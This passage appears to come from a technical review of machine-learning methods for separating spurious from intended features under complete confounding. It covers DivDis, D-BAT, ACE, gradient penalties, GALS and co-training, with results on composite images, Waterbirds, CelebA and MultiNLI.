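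For unbalanced pools, Daniels and colleagues used a version that combines the two rankings and selects the strongest disagreements of either kind. A pool of 1,000 images from their CelebA task at a mix rate of 0.5 would contain about 490 conflicts of one kind and 10 of the other. Dividing a bound of 0.1 equally between the two rankings would force about 40 wrong selections. The combined ranking can fill all 100 places with real conflicts.

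ACE therefore assumes a minimum mix rate instead of requiring one particular rate, but the user still has to choose that minimum. Daniels and colleagues suggest trying several values and keeping the highest one that does not noticeably worsen the loss on held-out data, since the loss should rise once the minimum exceeds the true rate. They used the true mix rates and test results to decide what counts as noticeable, so someone without that information might not choose as well.

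These results are about the losses, not accuracy. Experiments at different mix rates, described in a later section, broadly follow the same pattern.

### The two-dimensional case

Benoit and colleagues worked out which classifiers DivDis and D-BAT would find on the earlier toy problem. In that problem, one class occupies the upper left quarter of a square and the other the lower right, and the candidate classifiers are straight lines through the centre. The intended classifier is the vertical line, which separates left from right, and the spurious one is the horizontal line, which separates top from bottom. The other two quarters contain the conflicting points.

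Benoit and colleagues assume that standard training finds the horizontal line, and they ask which line each method finds second. To compare the losses fairly, they used a version of DivDis that trains its classifiers in sequence, as D-BAT does. Their Proposition 1 gives these answers, restated here in terms of the mix rate:

| Mix rate of the pool | Second classifier from D-BAT | Second classifier from sequential DivDis |
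|---|---|---|
| 1 | vertical line (intended) | diagonal line |
| 0.5 | horizontal line with its answers reversed | vertical line (intended) |

At a mix rate of 1, the pool fills only the two conflicting quarters. D-BAT finds the vertical line because it disagrees with the first classifier's horizontal line everywhere in those quarters. This complete disagreement also means that the mutual information between the two lines' answers is at its maximum, so DivDis instead settles on a 45-degree diagonal that follows neither feature. The diagonal cuts both conflicting quarters in half and disagrees with the first classifier on half the pool.

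At a mix rate of 0.5, the pool fills the whole square. The vertical line disagrees with the horizontal one on exactly half of it, so DivDis finds the intended classifier. D-BAT's loss requires disagreement in all four quarters, and only the reversed horizontal line provides that, though it gets every training label wrong. The proof assumes that classifiers give every answer with certainty, so the loss for a single agreement is infinite and outweighs any finite loss on the labels.

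Between these rates, DivDis's second line rotates gradually from the diagonal to the vertical, reaching about 56 degrees at a mix rate of 0.75. Under the assumption of certainty, D-BAT's line jumps to the reversed horizontal as soon as the pool includes agreeing regions. When Benoit and colleagues trained real linear classifiers, whose answers are less than certain, D-BAT's line also rotated gradually. They have no proof for ordinary DivDis, which trains its heads together, but in their experiments it too found the intended line only at 0.5.

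The proposition helps to settle a dispute between the inventors of the two methods, in which each side was right about the pool it used. Pagliardini and colleagues call mutual information "theoretically the wrong measure" because it selects the diagonal on this kind of problem, but they sampled their pool only from the conflicting quarters. Lee and colleagues' pool covered all four quarters, and on that pool mutual information selects the vertical line.

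The result also depends on the first classifier following only one feature. Daniels and colleagues point out that when neither feature is much easier to learn than the other, standard training may produce a boundary that cuts through the conflicting examples. Suppose the first classifier is the diagonal and the mix rate is 1. Among the lines that fit the labels, the horizontal and the vertical would disagree with it most, each on half of the pool. The second classifier could then follow one of the features, but neither classifier would follow the other.

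### Why the right minimum may go unfound

A proper loss guarantees only that no other pair of classifiers scores better than the correct pair, though others may score equally well. Daniels and colleagues note that standard training is also proper in this sense. The animal and background classifiers together have zero error on the labelled data, but so do two copies of the background classifier.

ACE's loss rules out two identical heads but allows many other pairs. On the pool of 100 with a bound of 0.1, the heads must disagree on ten photographs. Suppose one head always follows the background, and the other follows the animal for five cows on sand and five camels on grass but the background everywhere else. This pair would have zero loss, but the second head would still be wrong on the other ten conflicting photographs. The heads could also divide the pool by something unrelated, such as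 brightness, as long as both still fit the labels. Daniels and colleagues list this among the method's fundamental limitations.

Requiring independence also doesn't ensure that the heads learn the animal and the background. In a balanced pool, a DivDis head that follows the background is independent of one that follows the animal, but it may also be independent of one that responds to the time of day. The labels rule out the time-of-day head only if it gets the labelled photographs wrong, and a flexible network can fit those photographs while using the time of day on others.

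Training also does not search every possible classifier. It changes the network's weights in small steps from a random start and may stop at a suboptimal solution. Daniels and colleagues therefore describe a proper loss as necessary but not sufficient for finding the true concepts, even with a complete search, and only expect it to work better in practice. An improper loss can sometimes succeed because the label loss and the network's inductive bias also influence the result. For instance, if the weight on disagreement is small enough, D-BAT's second model may still agree with the first on cows on grass.

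### Smooth losses and counted disagreements

Minimising one of these losses might not maximise disagreement, even if that is all the designer wants. The number of inputs on which two classifiers disagree changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for training, and researchers minimise a smooth substitute instead. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, examined whether such substitutes are Bayes consistent, meaning that as the substitute approaches its best value, the true objective also approaches its own. The true objective here is the weighted disagreement rate on the new data minus the error rate on the source data.

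They proved that two published losses fail this test when there are more than two classes. One comes from *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022), which uses disagreement to detect data changes that would reduce a model's accuracy. This loss trains a classifier to disagree with the answer "cow" by rewarding it for spreading its probability evenly over all other classes.

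The problem arises on inputs that occur in both the training data and the pool, such as cows on grass. Suppose the classes are cow, camel and horse, and disagreement on such an input counts 1.5 times as much as fitting its label. The true objective favours any answer other than "cow", but the smooth loss is lowest when the classifier gives "cow" a probability of 0.4 and the other two 0.3 each. "Cow" is still the most probable answer, so the classifier agrees despite minimising its loss perfectly. With only two classes, "camel" would get the remaining 0.6 and the classifier would disagree.

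Marchant and colleagues say that D-BAT's loss lacks a guarantee of consistency, but they don't prove it inconsistent. Their proof also has limited relevance to the many confounded tests that have two classes. They designed a new loss that is consistent, and it produced a larger measured difference in disagreement than existing losses in almost 80% of the cases they tried. Those cases involved estimating a model's error on new data, where the goal is to find the greatest possible disagreement. Greater disagreement can be a disadvantage when a designer wants to recover two confounded features. In the pool of 100 photographs, for example, the correct candidates should disagree on only 20.

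## Experiments with composite images

A composite image joins pictures from separate collections so that each picture predicts the label. Experimenters know which features the image contains and can set how often those features agree. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, used composites to find out which of two perfect predictors a network learns, and many later researchers have reused their design.

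### Zeros with cars, ones with trucks

Shah and colleagues joined handwritten digits from MNIST to photographs from CIFAR-10. Every image in one class has a zero above a car, and every image in the other has a one above a truck. They padded the digits with black pixels to match the size of the photographs, so each combined image is 64 pixels high and 32 wide. They made 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Other researchers call these images dominoes and usually treat the vehicle as the intended feature and the digit as the spurious one.

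A network that scores 100% on the test images could be using the digit, the vehicle or both. To find out which, Shah and colleagues kept each image's vehicle and label but replaced its digit with a randomly chosen zero or one, so that the digit and vehicle conflicted in about half of the images. A network that uses only the digit then gets about half of the labels right, while one that uses only the vehicle gives the same answers as before. They also ran the reverse test, keeping the digits and randomising the vehicles. Both tests are necessary because a fall in accuracy when the digits are random shows that the network uses the digits, but not whether it also uses the vehicles. If its answers stay the same when the vehicles are random, it doesn't use them.

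Shah and colleagues trained four standard image networks, MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, and measured how well each network's outputs ranked one class above the other. On this scale, 1 is perfect and about 0.5 is chance. With random vehicles, all four networks still scored 1.00. With random digits, they scored between 0.50 and 0.53. Results were almost the same with ones and fours as the digits, or with airplanes and ships as the photographs.

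The networks could learn to recognise the vehicles. GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy when it trained on the cars and trucks alone. The vehicle always matches the label, but a network sometimes misidentifies the vehicle, so in practice the digit is a slightly more reliable guide to the label as well as an easier one.

Randomising the vehicles barely changed the networks' answers or raw scores, so a network was about as confident about a zero above a truck as about a zero above a car. Looking for low confidence would therefore not reveal the conflicting examples.

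### Why one feature wins

Shah and colleagues attribute these results to simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to rely on the simplest predictive feature and ignore more complex ones. They measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight cuts needed to separate the classes using that feature alone. To test the idea, they made artificial data in which one coordinate separates the classes with a single cut. Along every other coordinate, the classes alternate in five or seven bands, so separating them takes four or six cuts.

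Networks trained on these data used only the simplest coordinate, even when there were 249 harder ones. They also did this when it was less reliable than the others. In one experiment, the simplest coordinate could predict only 95% of the labels, while each seven-band coordinate could predict all of them. The networks still relied on the simplest one and got about 95% of the test examples right, although the same networks reached about 100% without it.

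Shah and colleagues first trained a network on seven-band coordinates alone, then continued training on data that also contained the single-cut coordinate. This helped somewhat, as the resulting network used both kinds of coordinate. When they blended the network's weights with at least an equal share of random weights before the second stage, it ended up using only the single-cut coordinate.

Dominoes are not ideal for testing why a network relies on one feature over another, because a digit and a photograph differ in many ways besides simplicity. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) put several features, called cues, into a single object. The experiments used DSprites, a collection of simple shapes on a black background, with colour added. Each cue had the same number of categories and predicted the label perfectly in training.

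Suppose small red squares have label 1, medium green triangles have label 2, and large blue ellipses have label 3. Given a small blue triangle, a network that follows size will answer 1, one that follows shape will answer 2, and one that follows colour will answer 3. Scimeca and colleagues tested networks on all combinations and scored the answers against each cue. With three classes, a network that follows colour perfectly scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for every other cue.

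They trained three kinds of network, each from ten random starting points. All three relied mainly on colour, scoring near 100% on it. A plain feedforward network and a vision transformer scored at chance on the other cues. ResNet20, a convolutional network, made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels here, so a network can use one feature and neglect another even when they are not in separate parts of the image.

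To estimate each cue's complexity, Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest version of ResNet20 that could learn the cue with less than 1% training error. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. For orientation, even 273,000 were not enough. This ranking matches the order in which ResNet20 relied on the cues. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) had earlier found a similar pattern using training time to measure complexity. The network in that study favoured a low-level cue over symbols, which took by far the most passes through the data to learn.

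Scimeca and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that many more weight settings produce simple rules than complex ones, so training is more likely to arrive at a simple one. To test this, they disturbed the weights of networks that already relied on shape, size or orientation, then resumed training on the confounded data. As the disturbance grew, the networks moved towards colour. Networks that started with colour stayed with it even after large disturbances. However, the explanation doesn't fit every detail, because shape withstood disturbance better than size, which was the simpler cue by their measure.

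Scimeca and colleagues also trained networks on photographs of faces in which age, gender and ethnicity all predicted the label. The networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. None of the three fully accounted for the networks' accuracy on examples where all three agreed, and the researchers suspect that the networks also used an unlabelled cue. Such a cue is harder to rule out in photographs than in images assembled from known parts.

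### Whether the unused feature is still inside the network

A network can represent a feature internally without using it to answer. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested whether the network represented the half of the domino image it did not use. The top half of their images always showed a zero or a one. The bottom half, the intended feature, came from one of three pairs: sevens and nines, coats and dresses, or cars and trucks.

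They trained a ResNet-20 from random weights on each version. When the halves always agreed in training, its worst-group accuracy was 0% on all three versions. The same failure gives an average accuracy of 50% over equal numbers of agreeing and conflicting examples.

One way to test whether a network has learned the bottom feature is to replace the top digit with black and see whether the network can still classify the image. Kirichenko and colleagues point out a problem with this test. A one has fewer white pixels than a zero, so the network may treat a black top half as a one and continue to ignore the bottom.

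They therefore also trained a decoder, a logistic regression classifier that predicts the bottom half from the numbers the network computes just before its final layer. The labelled images for this step contained all four combinations of top and bottom in equal numbers. Even when the network's own training set was completely confounded, the decoder's worst-group accuracy was high for sevens and nines and for coats and dresses.

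A decoder could use a network's filter responses to separate coats from dresses even if the original training had taught the network nothing about clothing. A network trained only to tell zeros from ones has filters for edges and strokes. Because a convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, they also respond to the outline of a coat. Successful decoding therefore does not show that the network learned about coats and dresses during training and then failed to use that information.

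Kirichenko and colleagues measured this effect with a transfer control. They trained a network on the top digits alone, then retrained its last layer on complete dominoes with labels for the bottom half. The network could not have learned the bottom feature before this retraining, but it still reached 92.5% accuracy on sevens and nines, 92.1% on coats and dresses, and 61.4% on cars and trucks.

After training on completely confounded data, decoding accuracy was clearly higher than the control only for sevens and nines, at about 99% against 92%. It was comparable to the control for clothing and vehicles. High decoding accuracy for coats and dresses is therefore not evidence that the network learned about them from the confounded data. The control is in an appendix, so someone who reads only the main text could easily draw a stronger conclusion.

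However, when the halves agreed on 99% or 95% of the training images, decoding beat the control for all three pairs and almost matched a network trained on the bottom half alone. The network learned a good representation of the vehicle even when only 1% of the training images had conflicting halves.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested coloured digits, with each of five colours matched to a pair of digits. When colour and digit pair were completely confounded in training, a network trained the standard way had a worst-group accuracy of 0%, and retraining its last layer raised this to 77.3%. A network trained with no link between colour and digit reached 94.5%. They report no transfer control for this task, so it is unclear how much of the 77.3% depends on anything the network learned about digits from the confounded labels.

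*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) tested small networks on images that joined MNIST digits to CIFAR-10 photographs of vehicles. Longer training did not improve accuracy when the digits stopped predicting the label. The paper also reports some evidence that, during training, the networks lost random features they had started with, which might have helped them classify the photographs.

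The labels on the conflicting images identify which feature the designer meant, which retraining the last layer can't do by itself. With those labels, retraining only the last layer may be enough if the network already represents the intended feature well. Otherwise, as with the cars and trucks, the rest of the network has to change too.

### Recovering the vehicle

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on the original pairing of zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Their unlabelled pool had a mix rate of 0.5, which suits the method's loss.

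DivDis scored over 75% on the vehicles. Standard training scored about 50%, as did two methods designed for strong but incomplete correlation. Group DRO concentrates training on the group of examples with the highest loss, and JTT (Just Train Twice) trains a second model with extra weight on the examples that the first got wrong. The labelled data contained no conflicting examples for either method to emphasise. All the methods performed similarly when the labelled data resembled the pool.

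An average of 75% on agreeing and conflicting images could mean different things. A head that relied on the vehicle but often misclassified it might get about 75% of the images of each kind right. A head that sometimes still used the digit might get every agreeing image right but only half of the conflicting ones. Separate scores for the two kinds of image would distinguish these cases.

Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on dominoes with vehicles, dominoes with clothing, and coloured digits. In the coloured task, each of the ten digits had its own colour in training and a random colour in testing. They ran each task with a matched pool, drawn from the same distribution as the test images, and with an unmatched pool, which contained other objects. The unmatched pool for the vehicle task had zeros and ones above photographs of frogs, cats and other subjects, but no cars or trucks. For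 the unmatched version of the coloured task, they trained and tested on the digits 0 to 4 and used 5 to 9 as the pool.

| Task | Standard training, matched setting | D-BAT, matched pool | Standard training, unmatched setting | D-BAT, unmatched pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% | 90.2% | 27.1% | 90.1% |
| Digit and clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 52.9% | 89.0% |
| Digit and vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 50.0% | 58.0% |

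Chance is 10% for the coloured digits in the matched setting, 20% in the unmatched setting, and 50% for the dominoes. The scores are for the better of two models, which Pagliardini and colleagues chose using labelled validation images with a random spurious feature. This assumes that someone can label conflicting examples, though the labels are used only to choose between models.

D-BAT did well on clothing with a matched pool even though half of that pool consisted of agreeing examples, so a mismatch between pool and loss doesn't always ruin the result. The vehicle task was much harder, and D-BAT's advantage over standard training was 23.3 points with the matched pool but only 8 with the unmatched one. Unlabelled photographs of cars and trucks evidently helped a great deal, and a designer who can't foresee the new setting may not have comparable images.

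### Four features in one image

*Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) extended the dominoes to collages of four small images. Each collage has a handwritten digit, a photographed house number, an item of clothing and a CIFAR-10 photograph. Each image shows one of two classes, and in training all four predict the label. Each of the four test sets keeps one image predictive and randomises the other three.

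Their method trains many models at once but uses no unlabelled pool. It compares the models' input gradients, which measure how much a small change to each part of the input would change a model's score. Suppose an image has only two parts. If one model's gradient is (2, 0) and another's is (1, 0), both respond only to the first part. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives a penalty of 2. If the second model's gradient were (0, 1) instead, it would respond only to the second part and the penalty would be 0. Reducing the penalty tends to make the models use different parts.

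Teney and colleagues also trained ordinary models on collages in which only one block predicted the label. The scores of these models give a practical upper limit for each block. The table compares these limits with the scores of several sets of models trained on the fully confounded collages. Each score comes from the best model for that block.

| Models | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
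|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, one predictive block | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 models, standard training | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 8 models, gradient penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 32 models, gradient penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 96 models, gradient penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |

Thirty-two ordinary models with different random starts all used the digit. Even the best of them for each of the other blocks scored close to chance, so choosing from a large set does not fully explain the penalised models' higher scores. Their score of 61.7% on the photographs is 7 points below the ceiling of 68.7%, which the same kind of network reached when nothing else in the image predicted the label.

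Teney and colleagues found that each model usually did well on only one block, and that more models relied on the digit and clothing blocks than on the other two. They warn that training too few models could leave several features mixed together, while training too many could split one useful feature across models. They also calculated their scores as if the best model for each block were always chosen.

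Lee and colleagues added the DivDis result, using a pool in which the four blocks varied independently. With four heads, DivDis scored slightly higher than 16 of Teney and colleagues' models on house numbers (75.1% against 72.1%) and clothing (66.1% against 64.6%), but barely beat chance on the photographs. With two heads, it scored even lower on the three harder blocks.

Image size strongly affected the gradient penalty's results. Each block in the original collages is 8 pixels wide. When Lee and colleagues doubled the width and height, 16 models with the gradient penalty scored 99.8% on the digits and between 49.6% and 52.0% on everything else. DivDis kept most of its accuracy, with 73.0% on house numbers and 69.2% on clothing. Lee and colleagues suggest that comparing gradients across the input becomes harder as the number of pixels grows, whereas DivDis compares only the answers. Their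 version of the gradient method worked at the original size, so a simple programming error is unlikely to explain its failure on larger images.

### Features that are easy to separate

Composite images let experimenters tell precisely what went wrong, because they know the correct label for each part, can make the correlation between the parts exactly 100%, and can measure how well a network learns each part alone. Composite images also make the features easier to recover than they might be in other images.

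Each feature in a domino or collage has its own region. This particularly suits the gradient penalty, because the models can differ by responding to different pixels. A word written across a face would overlap with the expression. Some methods do not need separate regions, however. D-BAT reached 90.2% on the coloured digits, where the same strokes show both colour and shape.

The images also fall into distinct groups. Every vehicle in the matched pool is a car or a truck, with nothing in between, so a boundary between the two can pass through a wide gap. ACE's loss favours this kind of structure. D-BAT dropped to 58.0% with frogs and cats in the pool, which suggests that familiar groups matter, although that pool also had no examples of the objects in the test.

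Finally, one feature is usually much simpler than the other. The first model therefore relies almost entirely on the digit, leaving the second to find the vehicle. Shah and colleagues also made data whose predictive coordinates were all equally simple. Networks with different random starts relied on different coordinates, and averaging ten of them improved accuracy by about 20%. On data like these, repeating ordinary training a few times can find several features, so a diversification method needs to beat repeated training as well as a single network.

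## Experiments with filtered photographs and text

Researchers can also make a completely confounded training set by taking a benchmark in which a spurious feature usually agrees with the label and deleting every example where it doesn't. Lee and colleagues did this to Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, and added "CC" to the names to mark the complete correlation. The filtered sets have messier features and more uneven groups than the domino datasets.

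### Deleting the exceptions

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) set up all three benchmarks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* to test cases where the label is strongly but not completely correlated with a spurious feature. In Waterbirds, the label is the kind of bird (landbird or waterbird) and the spurious feature is the background. In their version of CelebA, the label is hair colour and the spurious feature is gender. The table shows which groups remain after filtering, along with the group sizes listed in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024).

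| Benchmark | Group | Training images | Validation images | Filtered training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | kept |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | removed |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | removed |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | kept |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 8,535 | removed |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 8,276 | kept |
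| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,874 | kept |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 182 | removed |

Filtering Waterbirds removes only 240 training images, or 5%. Filtering CelebA by hair colour and gender removes 73,016, or 45%, including the largest group. Most women in CelebA are not blond, so the filter itself creates much of the confounding.

Daniels and colleagues used this hair and gender version. Lee and colleagues instead made four CelebA tasks from other pairs of attributes. They paired each intended feature with a spurious one: a slightly open mouth with lipstick, attractiveness with smiling, wavy hair with high cheekbones, and heavy make-up with big lips.

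MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, each labeled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The people who wrote the contradictions often used "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", so these negation words are the spurious feature. Of the 206,175 training pairs, 67,376 are entailments without a negation word and 1,521 are entailments with one. The filtered set keeps only contradictions with a negation word and other pairs without one.

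With three labels, the confounding in MultiNLI-CC is not quite complete, because the absence of a negation word doesn't distinguish entailment from neutral pairs. Daniels and colleagues merged those two labels in their version, so the presence or absence of a negation word predicts every training label.

Lee and colleagues used each benchmark's original validation set, without its labels, as the unlabelled pool. In Waterbirds, half of the validation images of each kind of bird have a land background and half have a water background. This gives the pool a mix rate of 0.5, compared with 0.05 in the unfiltered training set, and makes bird and background statistically independent, as DivDis's loss requires.

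Filtered data can contain features that are harder to separate than the two halves of a domino. For example, lipstick and an open mouth occupy the same part of a face, and deleting a negation word changes a sentence's meaning. Waterbirds is less natural than it looks, because Sagawa and colleagues made it by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto landscapes from another.

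The filter also works only if every example is annotated for the spurious feature. CelebA has annotations for 40 attributes, and each benchmark task uses two of them. Other features may still predict many of the labels. For instance, lipstick often goes with gender and other make-up, so a network trained on the lipstick task might rely on any of these. The published scores cover only the two attributes chosen for each task.

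### DivDis on the filtered benchmarks

Each cell below gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy. Random guessing would score 50% on the two-label tasks and 33.3% on MultiNLI-CC.

| Task | Standard training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | 60.5% / 7.0% | 55.6% / 47.1% | 87.6% / 82.4% |
| CelebA, open mouth and lipstick | 70.9% / 57.0% | 71.6% / 59.3% | 90.8% / 85.6% |
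| CelebA, attractiveness and smiling | 73.1% / 41.1% | 71.6% / 61.3% | 79.5% / 68.5% |
| CelebA, wavy hair and cheekbones | 87.0% / 71.9% | 88.2% / 83.7% | 80.6% / 67.1% |
| CelebA, heavy make-up and big lips | 63.9% / 23.0% | 65.0% / 21.7% | 84.8% / 73.5% |
| MultiNLI-CC | 53.2% / 22.8% | 79.1% / 39.8% | 79.9% / 71.5% |

Lee and colleagues also tested JTT, but they printed two conflicting sets of CelebA scores for it. On Waterbirds-CC its worst-group accuracy was 26.5%.

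DivDis had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of the six tasks. On MultiNLI-CC, its average accuracy was less than a point above Group DRO's, but its worst-group accuracy was almost 32 points higher.

The exception was wavy hair and high cheekbones, where DivDis did worse than standard training on both measures. Standard training already classified 71.9% of the worst group correctly, which suggests that the network's inductive bias favoured wavy hair. Forcing the two heads to make different predictions may then have made the better one less accurate. Lee and colleagues do not explain the result, but it shows that diversification can worsen results when the default solution is already close to the intended one.

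### Separating the training from the choice

DivDis uses 16 labels from the new data to choose a head, so part of its advantage could come from those labels. To check, Lee and colleagues trained an ordinary ensemble of two networks on Waterbirds-CC and applied the same selection step to it.

| Method, with two heads or models | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble with selection | 36.0% |
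| Gradient penalty of Teney and colleagues | 33.4% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

Selection added only 1.2 points to the ordinary ensemble, probably because its two networks performed about equally well. The remaining 46.4 points must come from how DivDis trains its heads.

However, DivDis uses both a disagreement loss and the unlabelled pool, half of which consists of conflicting images, whereas the ensemble uses neither. The comparison does not separate the effects of these two differences. An ensemble trained on the pool without a disagreement loss would be a better control.

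The ensemble's 34.8% is also hard to reconcile with the 7.0% for a single network in the earlier table, because combining two such networks is unlikely to raise the score that much. The training settings probably differed. DivDis scores far above both figures, but the size of its lead depends heavily on which one is the baseline.

In another experiment, Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with two baselines, giving each method between 4 and 128 labelled images from the new data. One baseline was standard training with conflicting images added to the training set. The other was Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer retraining, with equal numbers of images from each group. DivDis did better with 4 labels than either baseline did with 128. It needed the labels only to choose between two heads, while the baselines needed them to learn the intended feature. DivDis also used the unlabelled pool,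 which the baselines did not.

### Choosing settings, and recovering both features

DivDis users must also choose a weight for the disagreement loss. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy on held-out source data worked well for choosing it, but they tested this on ordinary Waterbirds and CelebA, where the source data include exceptions. Daniels and colleagues argue that this method should fail under complete confounding, because a classifier that detects only the background already has perfect source accuracy. Across five completely confounded datasets, they found roughly no correlation between DivDis's loss on held-out source data and its error on the test data.

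A method that works on filtered data may not work well on the original benchmark. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) notes that methods designed for complete correlation underperform when the correlation is milder. On the original CelebA, JTT reached a worst-group accuracy of 81.1% when tuned on worst-group accuracy, compared with 55.0% for DivDis. When tuned only on average accuracy, JTT fell to 40.6% and DivDis stayed at 55.0%.

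In 2025 Daniels and colleagues scored the candidates on both features. DivDis recovered the bird more accurately than the background on the filtered version of Waterbirds, and hair colour more accurately than gender on the filtered version of CelebA. This is surprising, since both features predict the labels equally well and classifiers trained in the standard way rely more on background and gender.

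The gap was similar on unfiltered Waterbirds. DivDis scored 91.0% on the bird but 72.9% on the background, while ACE with an assumed mix rate of at least 0.5 scored 92.8% and 90.7%. The methods therefore differ little as bird classifiers, but ACE is better for learning both concepts, at least on this pool. A later section compares them at other mix rates.

### Telling a network where to look

A designer who can describe the task in words may not need an unlabelled pool. Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, using a fully correlated version of Waterbirds. They made it by generating new images rather than deleting existing ones, and it had 3,694 landbirds on land and 1,101 waterbirds on water.

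Their method, GALS, uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images with captions from the web. For each training image, Grad-CAM shows which regions CLIP matches to the phrases "an image of a bird" and "a photo of a bird". The result is a map A with values from 0 to 1, high on the bird if CLIP has found it. An ordinary image network then trains on the labels with an added penalty, which sums over all pixels:

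penalty = λ Σ | (∂y/∂x)(1 − A) |

Here ∂y/∂x is the gradient of the network's output y with respect to a pixel x, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Teney and colleagues compared the same kind of input gradient between models. A pixel with a gradient of 0.5 adds 0.05 to the sum if the map gives it 0.9, and 0.45 if the map gives it 0.1. The network can therefore reduce the penalty by responding less to the background. The network doesn't need CLIP after training.

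The table compares worst-group accuracy with and without exceptions in the training set. The attention branch network learns for itself which regions to emphasise.

| Method | 5% exceptions | No exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 73.1% | 34.3% |
| Attention branch network | 65.0% | 41.6% |
| GALS | 76.5% | 56.7% |

Removing the exceptions, which made up only 5% of the data, lowered worst-group accuracy by almost 39 percentage points for standard training and about 20 for GALS. CLIP alone had a worst-group accuracy of 43.5%, so it was not very good at telling landbirds from waterbirds. CLIP mainly helped GALS by locating the bird, and the network learned to classify the bird from the labels.

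Petryk and colleagues then used the same training images to teach the opposite concept. They relabelled the validation and test images by background and changed the phrases to describe a nature scene, an outdoor scene or a landscape. Standard training had a worst-group accuracy of 72.9%, and GALS raised it to 80.2%. The training labels were identical in both experiments, so the phrases indicated which concept was intended.

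They also tested whether the point in each image that most influenced the network's prediction fell on the bird. It did 59.3% of the time for GALS, 46.5% for standard training and only 26.0% for the attention branch network, even though the attention branch network had better worst-group accuracy than standard training. A higher score on conflicting images therefore does not always mean that a network attends more to the intended object.

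GALS's 56.7% and DivDis's 82.4% can't be compared fairly, because the images differed and DivDis had a pool of images and 16 labels from the new data. GALS also depended partly on such labels, since Petryk and colleagues chose its settings by accuracy on the validation set of ordinary Waterbirds, where half the images conflict, and reused those settings on the fully correlated set.

The method fails when CLIP can't find the object. It also can't separate features that share the same pixels, and Petryk and colleagues give the example of judging a person's age when race is the confounding feature.

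### Correcting a network's reasons

Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, studied confounded features that share the same pixels. They first trained a simple network on coloured digits. It scored 100% on the training set, where each digit had its own colour, and 23% on a test set where colour no longer predicted the digit. When the network misclassified a zero as a nine, Grad-CAM highlighted the strokes of the zero, which was the right region, even though the network was relying on their colour.

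They then made CLEVR-Hans, a collection of computer-generated scenes with several objects that vary in shape, size, material, colour and position. In one class, every scene contains a large cube and a large cylinder, but during training the large cube is always grey. A network could learn either "large cube" or "large grey cube", because both rules fit the training data. The collection has two versions, one with 13,500 images in three classes and one with 31,500 in seven.

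The system has two parts. The first converts the image into a table with a row for each object and entries for its attributes. The second classifies the scene from the table alone. A standard technique, integrated gradients, then estimates how much each entry contributed to the classification, so an explanation can show that the system relied on "grey" as well as "cube" and "large".

A person who sees this can reply with a rule such as "never focus on the color". The system turns the rule into a mask over the table and continues training with an extra loss on the forbidden entries. The rule can apply to one image, one class or the whole dataset, which matters if colour is irrelevant to some classes and essential to others.

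Stammer and colleagues found that converting images into tables did not stop the second part of the system from learning the confounded attributes. Correcting its explanations steered it away from those attributes, without requiring a scene with a large cube of another colour.

The correction works because the table already has separate entries for shape and colour. In CLEVR-Hans, the experimenters knew all the attributes in advance. With ordinary photographs, someone would first have to build a system that could identify the relevant attributes, including the spurious one, and much of the difficulty would lie in building it.

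### When the pool is confounded too

In the filtered benchmarks above, every unlabelled pool contains the groups missing from the training set. Jain, Tsipras and Mądry (2021), in *Combining Diverse Feature Priors*, tested what happens when the pool lacks those groups too.

The labelled set contained 500 blond women and 500 non-blond men from CelebA. Daniels and colleagues kept the same two groups, but in this experiment gender was the intended feature and hair colour the spurious one. The first pool had 1,000 images of each combination of hair colour and gender. A classifier that used only hair colour would score 50.2% on the test set.

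Jain and colleagues used their knowledge of the spurious feature to choose between features that fit the training labels equally well. One network received only the edges in each photograph, extracted by Canny edge detection, which removes most colour information. A second network, BagNet, processed only small patches at a time and so relied on texture and colour. In co-training, each network labels the images in the unlabelled pool that it is most confident about, and both train on the combined labels. They repeat this with more of the pool each time, and finally a standard network trains on all the resulting labels.

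| Method | Balanced pool | Confounded pool |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network, labelled images only | 67.1% | 67.1% |
| Edge network, labelled images only | 80.9% | 80.9% |
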